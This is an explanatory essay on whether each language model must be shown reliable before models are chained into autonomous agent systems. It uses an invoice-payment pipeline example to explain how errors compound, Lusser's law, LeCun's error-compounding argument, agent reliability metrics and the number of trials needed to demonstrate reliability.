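# Must a single language model be shown reliable before models are chained into autonomous systems?

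## The question and the claims it contains

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, such as an answer, a piece of code or an instruction to another program. In a chat window, a person reads each reply and decides what to do with it. Developers increasingly leave that person out. They link many model calls, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, and let the system file documents, change databases or send money with little supervision. Inside a company, this linking can happen piecemeal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a personnel department's system for new hires that has to coordinate with the IT department's system for access rights and the finance department's system for payroll.

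Some people argue that a developer must show that each model is reliable before chaining models into an autonomous system. They point out that errors multiply along a chain, and that unreliable parts can combine to fail in ways that none of them fails alone. Others disagree and point to the rest of engineering, where tested modules, checks and redundancy make a dependable whole out of fallible parts. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because the demand for reliable models can mean at least four things, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

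### A system that pays invoices

A company that receives 500 supplier invoices a week might set up three model calls to pay them automatically. The first, the reader, turns each invoice, usually a scanned page, into a record of the supplier, invoice number, items, total, currency and bank account. The second, the checker, receives that record and the company's contract with the supplier, compares prices, quantities and payment terms, and outputs either "pay" or "hold". The third, the payer, turns an approved record into a payment instruction, which ordinary banking software carries out. Nobody looks at individual invoices, but an accountant sees the totals at the end of the month.

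The reader, the checker and the payer are components, meaning that each is one model call, or one agent, that does a defined part of a larger task. They form a pipeline because they run in a fixed order and each receives the output of the one before it.

The company could also have built the system around an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses its own next actions. An agent told to "settle this month's invoices" might look up a contract amendment, write to a supplier about a missing order number, or reread a blurred page, and nobody would have set the order of those steps in advance. An agent that hands parts of the work to other agents is called an orchestrator, and those other agents are called sub-agents. The reader, checker and payer could each be a sub-agent with the same job as before, but the path through those jobs can now differ from one invoice to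 the next.

The same underlying model may do all three jobs, with different instructions for each. A model that copies totals from a page almost flawlessly may be poor at working out whether a discount clause applies, so a claim that a model is reliable needs to name the task. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people merge in casual talk: the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and control loop) and the deployed system, which also includes the other agents, the human operators and the organisation around them. In the invoice case, the accountant and her habit of looking only at monthly totals are part of the deployed system.

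### Testing a part and testing the whole

A modular test is a test of one component by itself. To test the reader, the company might have a clerk type the correct record for each of 1,000 old invoices, then count how often the reader's record matches. To test the checker, it might supply correct records and compare the checker's verdicts with an accountant's. An end-to-end test runs invoices through the whole system, with a dummy bank account attached, and compares the resulting payments with what the company owed.

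Software engineers have long used both kinds of test, usually many small ones and few large ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this arrangement to agents as a pyramid, with many fast tests of single tools at the bottom and slower tests that give more confidence at the top. Large tests can reveal a failure without showing which part caused it. Suppose a supplier who is owed €4,800 receives €480. Either the reader or the payer may have dropped a zero, and the payment alone doesn't show which. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) makes the same criticism of how developers evaluate coding agents. It argues that a test of the assembled parts is closer to real use but doesn't show which part broke.

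The small tests also have a limitation. The checker in the example was tested on records that a clerk had typed correctly, so the test measured per-step accuracy, the probability that one step is done correctly given correct input. In service the checker will receive whatever the reader produces, including a record with a dropped zero, and its test score does not show how it will handle such errors.

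### Accuracy and reliability

A component's average accuracy can differ greatly from its reliability. Average accuracy is the share of a set of test cases that the component gets right. Reliability is the probability that it performs correctly over repeated use under stated conditions.

A statement about reliability has to name its conditions, partly because accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that a model that reads suppliers' documents handles 99% of ordinary invoices correctly but only 60% of credit notes, the documents by which a supplier gives money back. If 2 in every 100 test documents are credit notes, the model's average accuracy is about 98%. If suppliers correct their year-end mistakes in January and 20 in every 100 documents are credit notes, the same model's accuracy falls to about 91%. The drop comes from a change in the operational profile, the mix of inputs that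 the system meets in actual use. The conditions include more than the inputs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which sets out a method for certifying systems of several agents, ties each certificate to the tested mix of tasks, the versions of the models and the way the parts are connected, so a model upgrade voids the certificate.

Repetition can also widen the gap between a good score and a reliable component. A company that pays 500 invoices a week wants to know how likely it is to get through the week without a wrong payment, and an average over single invoices only partly answers that. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), which describes a framework called HIP-LLM, therefore defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over N future requests. The gap can widen as N grows. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) notes that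 researchers might well regard a benchmark as solved at 99% accuracy, but a system that errs on one step in a hundred should be expected to fail about a hundred steps into a million-step task.

For the invoice system, "performing correctly" also has to include paying honest suppliers on time, though a late payment is perhaps a less serious failure than a payment to a fraudster. A checker that answered "hold" to everything would never release a wrong payment, but suppliers would soon stop delivering. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, guards against this problem by reporting both the share of requests that a system answers and the share of its answers that lack support.

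### Four claims

With these terms in hand, the demand for reliable models comes apart into the following claims.

1. (Reliability First) Each component must be highly reliable before anyone chains it to others.
2. (Measurement First) Developers must at least measure each component's reliability before chaining it, whether the figure turns out high or low.
3. (Modules Suffice) If every component passes its own tests, the system is fit for use.
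4. (Whole Only) Only tests of the whole system count as evidence that it is fit for use.

Reliability First can be false while Measurement First is true. Suppose the invoice reader gets 50 invoices in every 1,000 wrong, which is a poor record for software that handles money. The company adds a few lines of ordinary code that add up the items on each record and send it to a clerk if the sum differs from the total. If this check catches nine misreadings in ten, 5 wrong records in 1,000 get through and the clerk has 45 to correct. That may be good enough, even though the reader is not highly reliable. But the company can know this only if it has measured the reader's error rate. If the reader had misread 200 invoices in 1,000, the same code would have let 20 wrong records through and sent the clerk 180. The company also needs to know what sort of mistakes the reader makes, since adding up the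 items doesn't catch a wrong bank account number.

Modules Suffice fails in a different way. Suppose the clerk who prepared the reader's test recorded totals without sales tax, and the reader learned from its instructions to report them that way. The checker compares these totals with contract prices, which also exclude tax, and finds no fault. The payer then pays the recorded total, as it did in its own test, where totals included tax. For an invoice of €4,800 plus 20% tax, it sends €4,800 instead of €5,760. All three components passed their tests and did the same things in service, yet the system underpays every such invoice of that size by €960.

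This case is a counterexample to Modules Suffice, the claim that good components are enough, but it doesn't support Reliability First, the claim that they are necessary. If anything, it counts against Reliability First as a remedy, because the company could raise the reader's score to 100% on its test and would still underpay everybody. The fix is a rule at the connection between components about what "total" means. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want developers to write such rules down as assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component delivers if its input meets stated conditions.

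A defender of Modules Suffice may object that these were bad tests, and that a competent engineer would have fixed the meaning of "total" first. That is a fair objection, but it changes the claim. The claim now requires both that the components pass their tests and that somebody has shown the tests to fit together, and much of the support for the conclusion comes from the second requirement. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues more generally that good support for each of two inferences is not enough to support the longer inference that runs through both, because the conclusion of one study may not be the starting point of the other. According to Richard and colleagues, evidence about parts carries over to an assembly only if each component behaves much as it did under test once it is embedded, and the behaviour of the assembly can be worked out from its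 parts and their specified interactions.

This leaves Whole Only, which is attractive because the company cares about wrong payments and an end-to-end test counts them. If 10,000 realistic invoices lead to three wrong payments, a supporter can argue that the reader's own score doesn't matter. The complaint about diagnosis doesn't fully answer this, because the supporter can agree that modular tests help engineers find faults and still deny that they are evidence of fitness for use. The disagreement is over whether evidence about parts ever adds to what the end-to-end tests have shown, for instance about a rare kind of invoice that was not among the 10,000. If it never does, Modules Suffice is false and Measurement First loses most of its justification.

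### Who stands where

Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, reject Modules Suffice because agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) also reject it in *Beyond Component Testing*. They ask developers to validate whole courses of action, but stop short of Whole Only because they keep modular tests as a necessary foundation. Zhang comes closer to Whole Only by treating reliability as a property of the entire system, but still wants checks at the points inside it where the relevant facts are available.

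Meyerson and colleagues are the clearest opponents of Reliability First. They argue that small, fallible models suffice if the system corrects errors at every step. But they still make a modest demand of each model call, which must be likely to produce the right answer and no more likely to produce any single wrong one.

In *Position*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose safety layers around a single agent. Each layer is certified independently, and contracts join the layers so that each guarantees what the next one assumes. This is close to the amended version of Modules Suffice, in which the requirement includes the connections. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) hold that evidence about a component can support a claim about a system. They would like AI developers to supply safety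 cases for their models, which customers could then build into the safety cases for their own systems. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe for a stated use.

The word "before" in Reliability First is ambiguous. It could mean before anyone connects the components, or before the connected system handles real money. The second reading is the one worth debating, because the first seems hard to defend. A company can run the whole pipeline on dummy accounts, log each component's inputs and outputs, and measure the parts and the whole at the same time.

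"Highly" is harder to define, because how reliable the reader has to be depends on how many steps follow it and which errors those steps catch. At 99% accuracy the reader would get about five invoices wrong every week, which may be tolerable if the checker stops nearly all of them and intolerable if it stops none and the bank cannot recall a payment. Any reliability requirement for the parts therefore has to be calculated from the whole chain. The simplest calculation assumes that no step catches an earlier error and that every step must go right.

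## How failure probabilities combine along a chain

Suppose the reader, the checker and the payer each handle 99% of invoices correctly, and a payment is right only if all three handle the invoice correctly. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that no component catches another's mistakes. Out of 100 invoices, the reader handles 99 correctly. The checker handles 99% of those correctly, which leaves 98.01, and the payer handles 99% of the remainder correctly, which leaves about 97. A company with 500 invoices a week would therefore make about 15 wrong payments a week, compared with 5 if only one component ever made mistakes.

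The same reasoning works for any number of components. Suppose that n components must all work, that their reliabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one failure tells you nothing about the chance of another. Then

probability that the whole chain works = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When all n components have the same reliability p, the product of their reliabilities is pⁿ. Engineers call the rule of multiplying reliabilities the series rule, or Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser.

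### From flying bombs to the moon

The rule came from work on the V-1, the flying bomb that Germany launched at Britain in the Second World War. The first ten missiles all failed, according to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*. They exploded on the launch pad or came down early in the English Channel, although their makers had taken care over the quality of the parts. The engineers first assumed that a missile would be as reliable as its least reliable part. When that estimate proved too high, they tried the average reliability of the parts, which is higher still. Both estimates were too high because each extra part is another opportunity for the missile to fail.

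Høyland and Rausand describe Lusser as an outside consultant, but the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* places him in the V-1 test programme itself. He later ran the reliability section at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, where Wernher von Braun's team was developing rockets. Lusser, who died six months before the first moon landing in 1969, told the reporter Reid Collins there that "man can never go to the moon", because too much could go wrong, as Collins recalled in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law* (2003).

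Lusser's multiplication was sound. It gives a rocket's reliability from the reliabilities of its parts. To conclude "never", he also had to assume that engineers could not make the parts good enough or provide enough backups for the weak ones, and the product law has no bearing on that assumption.

### Small errors and long tasks

At 95% accuracy per step, a chain of 20 steps succeeds 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. To succeed 90% of the time over 100 steps, a chain needs an accuracy per step of 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.895%, which is roughly one error in 950 steps.

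Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule into a formula for the longest task that a model can manage. They assume that accuracy per step is constant and independent, and that any error ruins the task. If H is the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to s, then pᴴ = s, and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table applies both formulas to four levels of accuracy.

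| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 | about 10 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | about 6,930 | about 100 |

Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. When the single-step accuracy p is close to 1, the number of steps a model can complete with 50% probability is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles this horizon. Improving accuracy from 95% to 95.5% adds between one and two steps, while improving it from 99% to 99.5% adds about 69, although both gains are half a percentage point on a single-step test. The horizon can keep doubling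 while the gains in accuracy shrink, since horizons of 8, 16 and 32 steps need accuracies of about 91.7%, 95.8% and 97.9%.

This is a good reason not to judge progress by single-step scores. But a 50% success rate is low for a system that pays bills. Under the formula, the 50% horizon is about 69 times the 99% horizon, whatever the value of p. A model that can take 693 steps before its chance of success drops to 50% can take only about 10 if the company wants 99% of tasks done correctly.

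### LeCun's argument

The best-known use of the product formula in AI is Yann LeCun's argument that language models cannot be made dependable. LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has shown versions of the argument on slides since 2023. It applies within a single model call. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and choose each token based on the ones before it. *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024), defines e as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concludes that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is not fixable without a major redesign. In posts reproduced on a Japanese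 notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that if e were 1%, the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens, or roughly every 50 words. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them. LeCun has conceded part of this. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The Harvard slide doesn't mention independence, but by September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*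 quotes.

The most common reply is that models correct themselves. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that a model reasoning in writing can state a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. The chance of error then rises and falls, whereas under (1 − e)ⁿ it can only rise. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits the writer Gwern with this objection. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), by contrast, restates the original worry that the model itself cannot undo an early error.

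A model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write more tokens that withdraw it. Whether this rescues the answer depends on what counts as an error, and LeCun counts fewer things as errors than most of the replies assume. He defines an error as a token that takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so a slip that the model later corrects isn't an error, provided that an answer containing a correction still counts as correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar definition, under which an answer drifts only when the model has committed itself to a meaning from which it can't get back to the target. On this reading, self-correction doesn't invalidate the formula, but it makes e smaller, perhaps much smaller, than the rate of visible slips, so counting slips won't give e.

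LeCun's defenders in the forum thread make a better argument that doesn't depend on the formula. They argue that a model trained to imitate human text moves a little further from that text with every token it generates. For example, if it wrongly writes in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured, it continues as if that were true and drifts into nonsense. One defender adds that the model would need a vast collection of its own mistakes, with corrections, to learn how to recover. This is a reason to expect few recoveries, but only from models that learn solely by imitation. Developers now also train models by rewarding successful results, and Sinha and colleagues note that such training can teach a model to correct its earlier mistakes.

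The same defender complains that halving e would be an outstanding feat but would only double the length of coherent text. Sinha and colleagues start from the same arithmetic and find it encouraging. They disagree about how hard it is to halve an error rate, which the formula doesn't determine. The formula also isn't specific to autoregressive models, since it holds for any process with a constant chance of fatal error at each step, including a clerk copying figures by hand. To show that language models are doomed, LeCun would have to show that e cannot become small compared with 1/n for the lengths that people need. His argument lacks this step, and Lusser's forecast about the moon lacked a similar one.

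### When errors fall on the same tasks

If 100 tasks have 20 steps each, and every step goes wrong in exactly 5 of the 100 tasks, there are 100 errors in all. If all the errors fall in the same five tasks, the other 95 are flawless. If they fall independently, about 36 tasks are flawless, and if each task gets exactly one error, none are. Accuracy per step is 95% in each case, so that figure alone is a poor guide to how often the whole chain works.

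For any pattern of errors, the chance that all n steps succeed lies between two limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ probability that all steps succeed ≤ smallest pᵢ

These are the Fréchet inequalities. The upper limit holds because the whole chain can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. The V-1 engineers assumed this limit when they looked only at the least reliable part. The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the steps' individual chances of failure. For 20 steps at 0.95, the limits are 0 and 0.95. For three steps at 0.99, they are 0.97 and 0.99, so the invoice company should expect between 5 and 15 wrong payments a week, however the errors are correlated.

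Where a chain's success rate falls between the limits depends on why its steps fail. Often the cause is a feature of the task, such as a blurred page or an unusual contract. Suppose that a system never errs on 90% of its tasks and gets each step right only half the time on the other 10%. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, yet over 20 steps it completes about 90% of its tasks, rather than the 36% expected if errors were independent. Correlated errors make a second opinion less useful, but they help a chain in which every step must succeed, because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks. A chain does worse than the product of its step accuracies only when errors at different steps fall on the same task less often than they would by chance. For example, if a reader fails only on scanned invoices and a checker fails only on electronic ones, they never fail on the same invoice, so each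 failure spoils a different payment.

A developer can avoid the independence assumption by measuring each step's accuracy only on tasks where all the earlier steps succeeded. The product of these accuracies always equals the chance that every step succeeds. In the example with the hard 10%, the second step succeeds on 97.4% of the tasks that got through the first. By the tenth step the figure is 99.99%, because hardly any hard tasks are left. Multiplying the figures for all the steps gives the correct 90%.

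A modular test doesn't usually measure this. The checker's test on error-free records includes invoices that the reader would have garbled, which may well be the hardest for the checker too. Correlations also matter within a single answer. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) ties the rate at which reliability declines with length to the correlations between tokens, which differ from task to task.

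### Uneven accuracy, recovery and unnecessary steps

Variation in accuracy between steps affects a chain's success rate less than one might expect. If ten steps are 100% accurate and ten are 90% accurate, the chain succeeds 35% of the time, almost the same as for 20 steps at 95%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* nevertheless bases its reply to LeCun mainly on uneven accuracy. It argues that a few key tokens account for most of the risk, and replaces (1 − e)ⁿ with a product of two terms, one for the k key tokens and one for the other n − k, which have a much lower error rate.

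Suppose that an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and that the rest have an error rate of 0.001%. The answer is correct about 60% of the time. If every token had an error rate of 1%, it would almost never be correct, but a uniform rate equal to the average, about 0.05%, also gives 60%. The example is therefore a good reason not to apply 1% to every token, but it gives little reason to doubt that accuracy falls exponentially with length. The decline stops being exponential only if key tokens make up a smaller share of longer answers, which is plausible for a contract full of boilerplate but much less so for a long calculation.

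It is a bigger problem if accuracy falls as a task goes on, because short tests then overestimate accuracy on the later steps. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell in this way when models had to keep a running sum.

Recovery makes a larger difference. Miranda suggests comparing the product formula with a model in which a system can leave the track and return. Let e be the chance of leaving the track at each step and r the chance of getting back. Over a long run, the system is on track r/(e + r) of the time. With e at 1% and r at 20%, that is about 95%, however long the task. Without recovery, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about 0.004%. Miranda leaves it to experiments to show which of the two fits real systems, particularly those with a program that checks each step and lets the model try again. The answer will also vary within a system, since the invoice company can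 reread a blurred page as often as it likes but may not be able to recall a payment.

Finally, the product formula applies only to steps that must all succeed. An agent that takes 20 steps to pay a bill may spend 12 of them on searches that turn out not to matter. At 95% accuracy per step, the 8 steps that do matter all succeed 66% of the time. Backups also let a task succeed when one part fails. If the payer can use either of two bank connections, and each works 95% of the time independently of the other, both fail in only 0.25% of cases.

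### What the argument proves

When every step is necessary and no step repairs another's errors, a chain cannot be more reliable than its weakest step. If the invoice reader gets 40% of credit notes wrong and no later component corrects them, the company will mishandle at least 40% of its credit notes, however well the checker and the payer otherwise work. Reliability First is true to this extent, whether or not the steps fail independently.

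The lower limit is more useful to people who want to build systems out of tested modules. If the components' error rates add up to 1%, the chain succeeds at least 99% of the time, however the errors are correlated. A designer with 20 steps can therefore allow each one an error rate of 0.05%. Assuming independence would raise this allowance only to 0.0502%, so independence hardly matters when the components are very good. It matters much more with mediocre components, because a chain of 20 steps that each fail 5% of the time could succeed anywhere from 0 to 95% of the time, and the developer has to run the chain to find its actual success rate.

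All of these results assume that the components' error rates in service are known, but missile engineers found those rates hard to obtain. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability* (1954) argues that laboratory tests can't practically reproduce the mixture of stresses a missile meets, and recommends estimating the reliability of the whole missile from test flights. In *What Reliability Means to SAC*, Anderson (1960) made a related complaint on behalf of the US Strategic Air Command, whose plans depended on the missiles. He told manufacturers that the reliability figure for a weapon "is not simply the product of all applicable measured success ratios". A missile that worked in Florida and California might do worse in Wyoming, and the samples were small. If 5 out of 10 firings succeed, Anderson pointed out, the 80% confidence interval for the true reliability runs from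 27% to 73%.

A small error in measuring a component's accuracy can become a large error in the predicted reliability of a chain. A component that is really 98% accurate can easily score 99 out of 100 on a test. Over a chain of 100 independent steps, that score would predict a 37% chance of success, when the true chance is 13%.

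## What it takes to establish that one model is reliable

A model that scores 99 out of 100 on a test could have a true accuracy anywhere in a wide range, and testing more cases narrows that range. But a bigger test helps little until someone has decided what counts as a failure and which cases the model will handle. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

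Defining failure takes some thought even for the invoice reader. A wrong bank account number is clearly a failure, but a missing accent in a supplier's name probably isn't. Suppose the model reads 950 of 1,000 invoices correctly, refers 40 to a clerk because it can't read them, and gets 10 wrong. Its failure rate is 1% if referrals count as successes and 5% if they don't. Pan and colleagues would count a justified referral as a success, but they would count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure.

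### Twelve metrics

Most tests of agents report only the share of tasks the agent completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds twelve metrics, grouped under four headings taken from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Heading | Metric | What it measures |
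|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
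| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when users reword the instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success carries higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
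| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when the agent does break a rule |

For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times. If the agent succeeds in a share p of the runs, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the metric is the average over all tasks. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. A model that misread every credit note would therefore be perfectly consistent on them. A company that knows about this weakness can send all its credit notes to a clerk, but it can't plan around intermittent errors.

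The robustness metrics are ratios, capped at 1. If the checker gives the right verdict on 90% of invoices with the company's usual instructions and on 81% when someone rewords them, its prompt robustness is 0.9.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. A checker that is right 95% of the time and gives every verdict 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But an accountant can't use that confidence to find the 25 wrong verdicts in a week's 500, because it is the same for all of them. She needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the right verdicts than on the wrong ones. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

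Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Their overall reliability score is the average of the scores for the other three headings, and they leave safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two common measures of repeated performance have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task at least once in k tries. Pass^k, which Rabanser and colleagues credit to Yao and others (2024), is the probability that it succeeds in all k tries.

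Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success each time it tries any task. Over five independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A second agent always succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 20, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%. The two agents have the same average accuracy, but only the second always gets the same result when it repeats a task.

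Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the right measure when somebody can recognise a success, as when a programmer tests five drafts and keeps one that works. A model that makes payments gets one attempt at each, so its pass@5 is irrelevant.

Pass^k can also mislead, because it measures success on repeats of the same task, while a company mostly wants to know about a run of different tasks. If the company draws five tasks at random from the usual mix, the second agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right, so it gets all five right about 33% of the time, just like the first agent. A high pass^k is good evidence that an agent's results are repeatable, but it doesn't show that the agent will get through a week of different invoices without a mistake.

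### What the Princeton group found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which requires an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps to reach a short answer. They also used τ-bench, in which the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state.

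The researchers ran each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in word choice, to zero where a model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. They had another model, GPT-4o, reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also injected faults into about one tool call in five, changed date formats and field names, and asked each agent after it finished how confident it was. GPT-4o then judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

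Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. Most coped well with faults and changed formats, but some did markedly worse when the instructions were reworded, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem.

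Newer models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Calibration also improved. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some recent models discriminated poorly on both. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists a τ-bench discrimination score of 0.52 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Random confidence would score 0.5, so a company couldn't rely on such an agent to flag its own doubtful payments.

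The group updates its results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026 the tracker covered 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and nothing on the tracker was more recent than May 2026. According to the tracker, the four newest models are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but their reliability has not improved nearly as fast. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced.

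This claim needs some care because accuracy and the reliability score are on different scales. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the 15 agents range from 12.9% to 79.2% in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.85 in reliability score. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap to a perfect score each new model has closed. The table shows this for three cases, using the Google page and Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

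| Models and benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability score | Accuracy gap closed | Reliability gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 50% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 37% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 | 48% | 42% |

On this measure, reliability lags in all three cases, though only slightly in the last. The lag is much larger on GAIA's open-ended questions than on τ-bench's structured ones.

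The reliability score also differs from reliability in the sense of performing correctly over repeated use. The least accurate agent on GAIA gets 87% of its runs wrong but still has a reliability score of 0.69. Its outcome consistency, 0.84, equals that of agents that answer 73% and 79% of the questions correctly, presumably because it fails so regularly. For a company that needs correct payments, the rise in Gemini's GAIA accuracy from 52.5% to 76.2% is itself a gain in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their usage differs from the classical one and call their metrics a "working operationalization".

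The score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that knew only its average success rate, and stated it as its confidence after every task, would get a Brier score of 0.75 at Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on GAIA and 0.82 at Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The real models got 0.71 and 0.78, so both would have scored better by always stating their average. The gain from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro is about what higher accuracy alone would bring.

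Rabanser and colleagues argue that all of this will still matter as models improve. A model that is always right is also always consistent, but two models with the same accuracy short of 100% can fail in very different ways. In the invoice system, a reader that fails only on handwritten pages is easier to guard against than one that fails on any page at random. In narrow jobs, a model may come close enough to 100% that the number of remaining failures matters more than their pattern, but it is difficult to show that failures really are that rare.

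### How many trials it takes

Suppose that the company wants to show that the reader fails on fewer than 1 invoice in 1,000. It tests n invoices, chosen independently from those it will meet in use, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

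The number of flawless trials needed is approximately 3 divided by the failure rate. At 500 invoices a week, 2,995 invoices take about six weeks to accumulate, and somebody has to check each one by hand.

A good reader may well fail this test. One that errs once in 3,000 invoices is three times better than the claim requires, but has only a 37% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without an error. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to err less often than about once in 58,000 invoices. The company can plan a test that allows one failure, but it then needs about 4,740 trials.

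The same arithmetic applies to a chain. For a chain of 100 steps to succeed 90% of the time, each step must be about 99.895% accurate. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 2,844 flawless tests of a single step. Alternatively, the company can test the whole chain with 29 flawless runs, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Those runs contain 2,900 steps, so the amount of work is about the same, but only the full runs test how the steps depend on one another, such as how step 40 handles step 39's output.

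This comparison assumes that the chain repeats one kind of step 100 times. If the steps are 100 different jobs, the company needs 284,400 tests in total to show that each is 99.895% accurate. The 29 full runs would still be enough for the chain as a whole.

Testing soon becomes impractical as failures get rarer. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show this through flight testing alone, a single aircraft would need to fly for about 342,000 years without a catastrophe. Nobody expects a system that pays invoices to meet that standard, but a company that wants to show that fewer than one payment in a million is ruinous would need three million flawless trials, or other evidence, such as a payment limit in the banking software.

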